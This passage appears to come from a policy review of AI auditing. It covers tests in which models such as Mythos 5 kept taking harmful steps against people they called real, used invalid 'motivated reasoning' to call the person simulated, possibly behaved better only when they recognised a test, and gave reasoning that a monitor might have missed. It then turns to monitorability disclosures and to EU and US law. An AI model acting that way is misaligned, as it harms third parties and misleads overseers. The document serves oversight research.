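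With about four added statements, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not that continuing would be harmful and outside the test's limits, but its actions did not change. With all 16 statements, it continued in all 25 runs, so it is unlikely that it would stop more than about 11% of the time. A lack of information about the person therefore does not explain its conduct. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues rightly find those three runs concerning, but the drop from 25 to 3 also shows that a clear prohibition had far more effect than the facts that justified it.

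Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued in situations where, when asked, they answered that doing so would harm real people. This gap between answers and actions depended partly on the question, and was clear in three models when the researchers asked only whether the person was real. A direct question may also bring up harm that the model had not considered during the task. The raw reasoning supports this possibility. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs in which it continued contained any explicit thought about harming real people or systems.

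Auditors could also see in the reasoning how Mythos 5 justified itself. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 clearly invalid arguments that models gave for thinking the person was simulated. One was that the person's software project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, which is true of many real projects. They found no clearly invalid arguments for the opposite conclusion. They call this pattern "motivated reasoning", in which the model tends to reach whatever conclusion lets it finish the task.

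Such reasoning could mislead anyone who takes it at face value. Anthropic concluded that one of its own monitors would probably have missed similar behaviour in another incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. An auditor therefore has to check the claims in a chain of thought against the evidence the model had, as well as looking for admissions of wrongdoing.

To find out whether the incident was a one-off, AISI ran models through 100 invented scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted the final harmful step in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while no other model did so in more than 8%. Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, did so in 0.3%. But the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, so AISI could not tell whether they behaved better or were just better at recognising tests. Astra stated in 89% of runs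 that its tools' responses were fabricated. The researchers left it out of their main analysis of the replays because it so often suspected a simulation, which makes replaying a decision less informative.

Järviniemi and colleagues could read every model's full reasoning and freely change the conditions, so they could test what influenced the decision. They suspect that training favoured reasoning that allows a model to complete its task, but they could not check this because they had no information about the training.

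AISI had a stake in the findings because it had run the test and its own safeguards had failed. It agreed terms with Anthropic under which a few researchers at each organisation saw unredacted transcripts. The two groups discussed their findings before each published its own analysis. AISI has also given METR access to the transcripts for a separate review.

### What developers disclose about monitorability

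Auditors will learn less from raw reasoning if models write down less of what influences them. An earlier version of *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, which Davies wrote with Oliver Guest, appeared at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2026. It proposed that developers report four indicators of monitorability and let third parties see raw reasoning. The November update treats this access as a fifth indicator and adds details of the model's architecture to the proposed disclosures, because a model can keep writing out its reasoning even after it no longer needs to.

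Davies and Bearman also checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. All three received the same mark on every indicator.

| Indicator | What developers would provide | Disclosure by the three developers |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party access | Raw reasoning and details of the architecture, for qualified outsiders | Partial |
| Naturalness | A score from 0 to 4 for how easily a person can follow the reasoning | Partial |
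| Faithfulness | Results from several tests of whether the text reflects the computation | Partial |
| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that escapes the monitor | Partial |
| Uplift | How much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with actions alone | Full |

Uplift is how much more harmful behaviour a monitor catches when it can read a model's reasoning as well as its actions. If a monitor catches 50% from actions alone and 80% with the reasoning, the uplift is 30 percentage points. Low uplift could mean that the reasoning has become uninformative or that action monitoring has improved, so auditors have to interpret it alongside the other indicators.

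Both versions find that no developer reports every indicator, but that each indicator has been reported by at least one. Davies and Bearman take this as a sign that full reporting is feasible. Their table supports a more modest conclusion, because uplift is the only indicator that any developer has fully disclosed. The developers also use different tests, which outsiders can rarely repeat. Davies and Bearman therefore want evaluators inside the companies, or another independent body, to repeat the audit with deeper access.

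The *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommends that developers publish monitorability evaluations. But publishing them may not preserve monitorability. OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessors and released it anyway, and Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational pressure may not be enough.

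### Duties to publish and rights to inspect

A law can require a company to hand over documents or let outsiders examine the model. These powers are very different because documents contain only what the company chose to test and record.

| Law or proposal | Documents | Inspection |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation for regulators, and a public summary of training data | The European Commission can evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so |
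| EU code of practice (voluntary) | A safety report on each of the most capable models | Developers agree to arrange outside evaluations in most cases |
| California's frontier AI law | Public safety plans and model reports, and incident reports to the state | No right to inspect |
| SAFE AI Act (US draft) | Not the main change | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies |

The AI Act comes closest to a general right of inspection. Under Article 92, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. It can do so when the company's documents are insufficient or when it is investigating a risk that could affect the EU as a whole. Only the Commission and the experts it appoints have this power, so a journalist or an injured person could not use it.

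The code of practice gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Constantin notes that the code's requirement to report monitorability to the EU's AI Office started as a request in the 2025 position paper. Signatories also agree to have independent evaluators test most of their riskiest models, but they choose the evaluators themselves and can go without one if they can't find anyone qualified.

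California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 2026. Model reports under the law must describe how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law doesn't require outside evaluation. New York's similar RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws require companies to report safety incidents but not to investigate them in any particular way or to keep particular evidence. Anthropic found its fourth incident in August only because it still had the transcripts from January, so a company that had deleted its transcripts would have had no such incident to report.

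*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three federal proposals, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest on inspection because its evaluators would work for the government rather than at the company's invitation. They could still grow too close to the staff around them, but the company could not end the arrangement if it disliked their findings.

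### From seeing a system to holding someone accountable

*Suspicious Minds* (2026), by Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter, starts from the incidents of summer 2026. It argues that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability, and that developers must not make AI more capable in ways that make it harder to scrutinise. According to LawAI, the legal research institute he directs, Winter also advised the European AI Office on its code of practice.

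The rain mission illustrates why monitorability could matter for accountability. A log that omits the planner's reasons is consistent with several faults, and a different person or company would be responsible for each. If nobody can recover the reasons, everyone involved can blame the others.

Liability law could make accountability less dependent on readable reasoning, because a court could assign responsibility without knowing a model's reasons. The SAFE AI Act, for example, would make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties, so an injured person would not have to show what the model was reasoning about. The reasoning would still matter, because a developer needs to know what caused the harm to prevent it from happening again. This kind of liability also applies only after the harm, and a court still needs to know which company's model acted.

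In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), the communication scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that seeing inside a system is not enough to hold it to account. Exposure changes behaviour only if the people exposed have something to lose and somebody has the power to act on what is revealed. Too much information can also hide what matters. Chiodo similarly says that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none.

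Ananny and Crawford also object to treating the algorithm as the thing to inspect, because its effects depend on the people and institutions around it. On the rain mission, an auditor with full access to the planner's weights would not learn from them that the operator had only 25 seconds to decide. Their argument is compatible with O'Keefe and Winter's, because readable reasons can be necessary for fair blame in many cases even though accountability also requires a regulator, court or customer that can impose consequences.

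Most people will never see this evidence, so their trust in a model has to depend partly on their trust in its auditor. They need to judge whether the auditor was competent, saw enough and was free to publish bad news. In the earlier calculation, a clean audit with the best tool in AuditBench lowered the chance of a hidden objective from 10% to about 4.5%. If the company kept half of the bad findings out of the report, the chance would fall only to about 7%. People can also wrongly dismiss a sound audit because they distrust whoever paid for it.

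Casper and colleagues conclude that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditors had and which methods they used. A report that also disclosed who paid, who chose the auditor and what the company had redacted would help the public judge the audit. A second auditor can help too, as METR's review may help AISI's investigation. But METR also worked on the Hugging Face case, tested OpenAI's monitors and received Anthropic's transcripts, so much of the public's trust in these companies already depends on one small group of evaluators.
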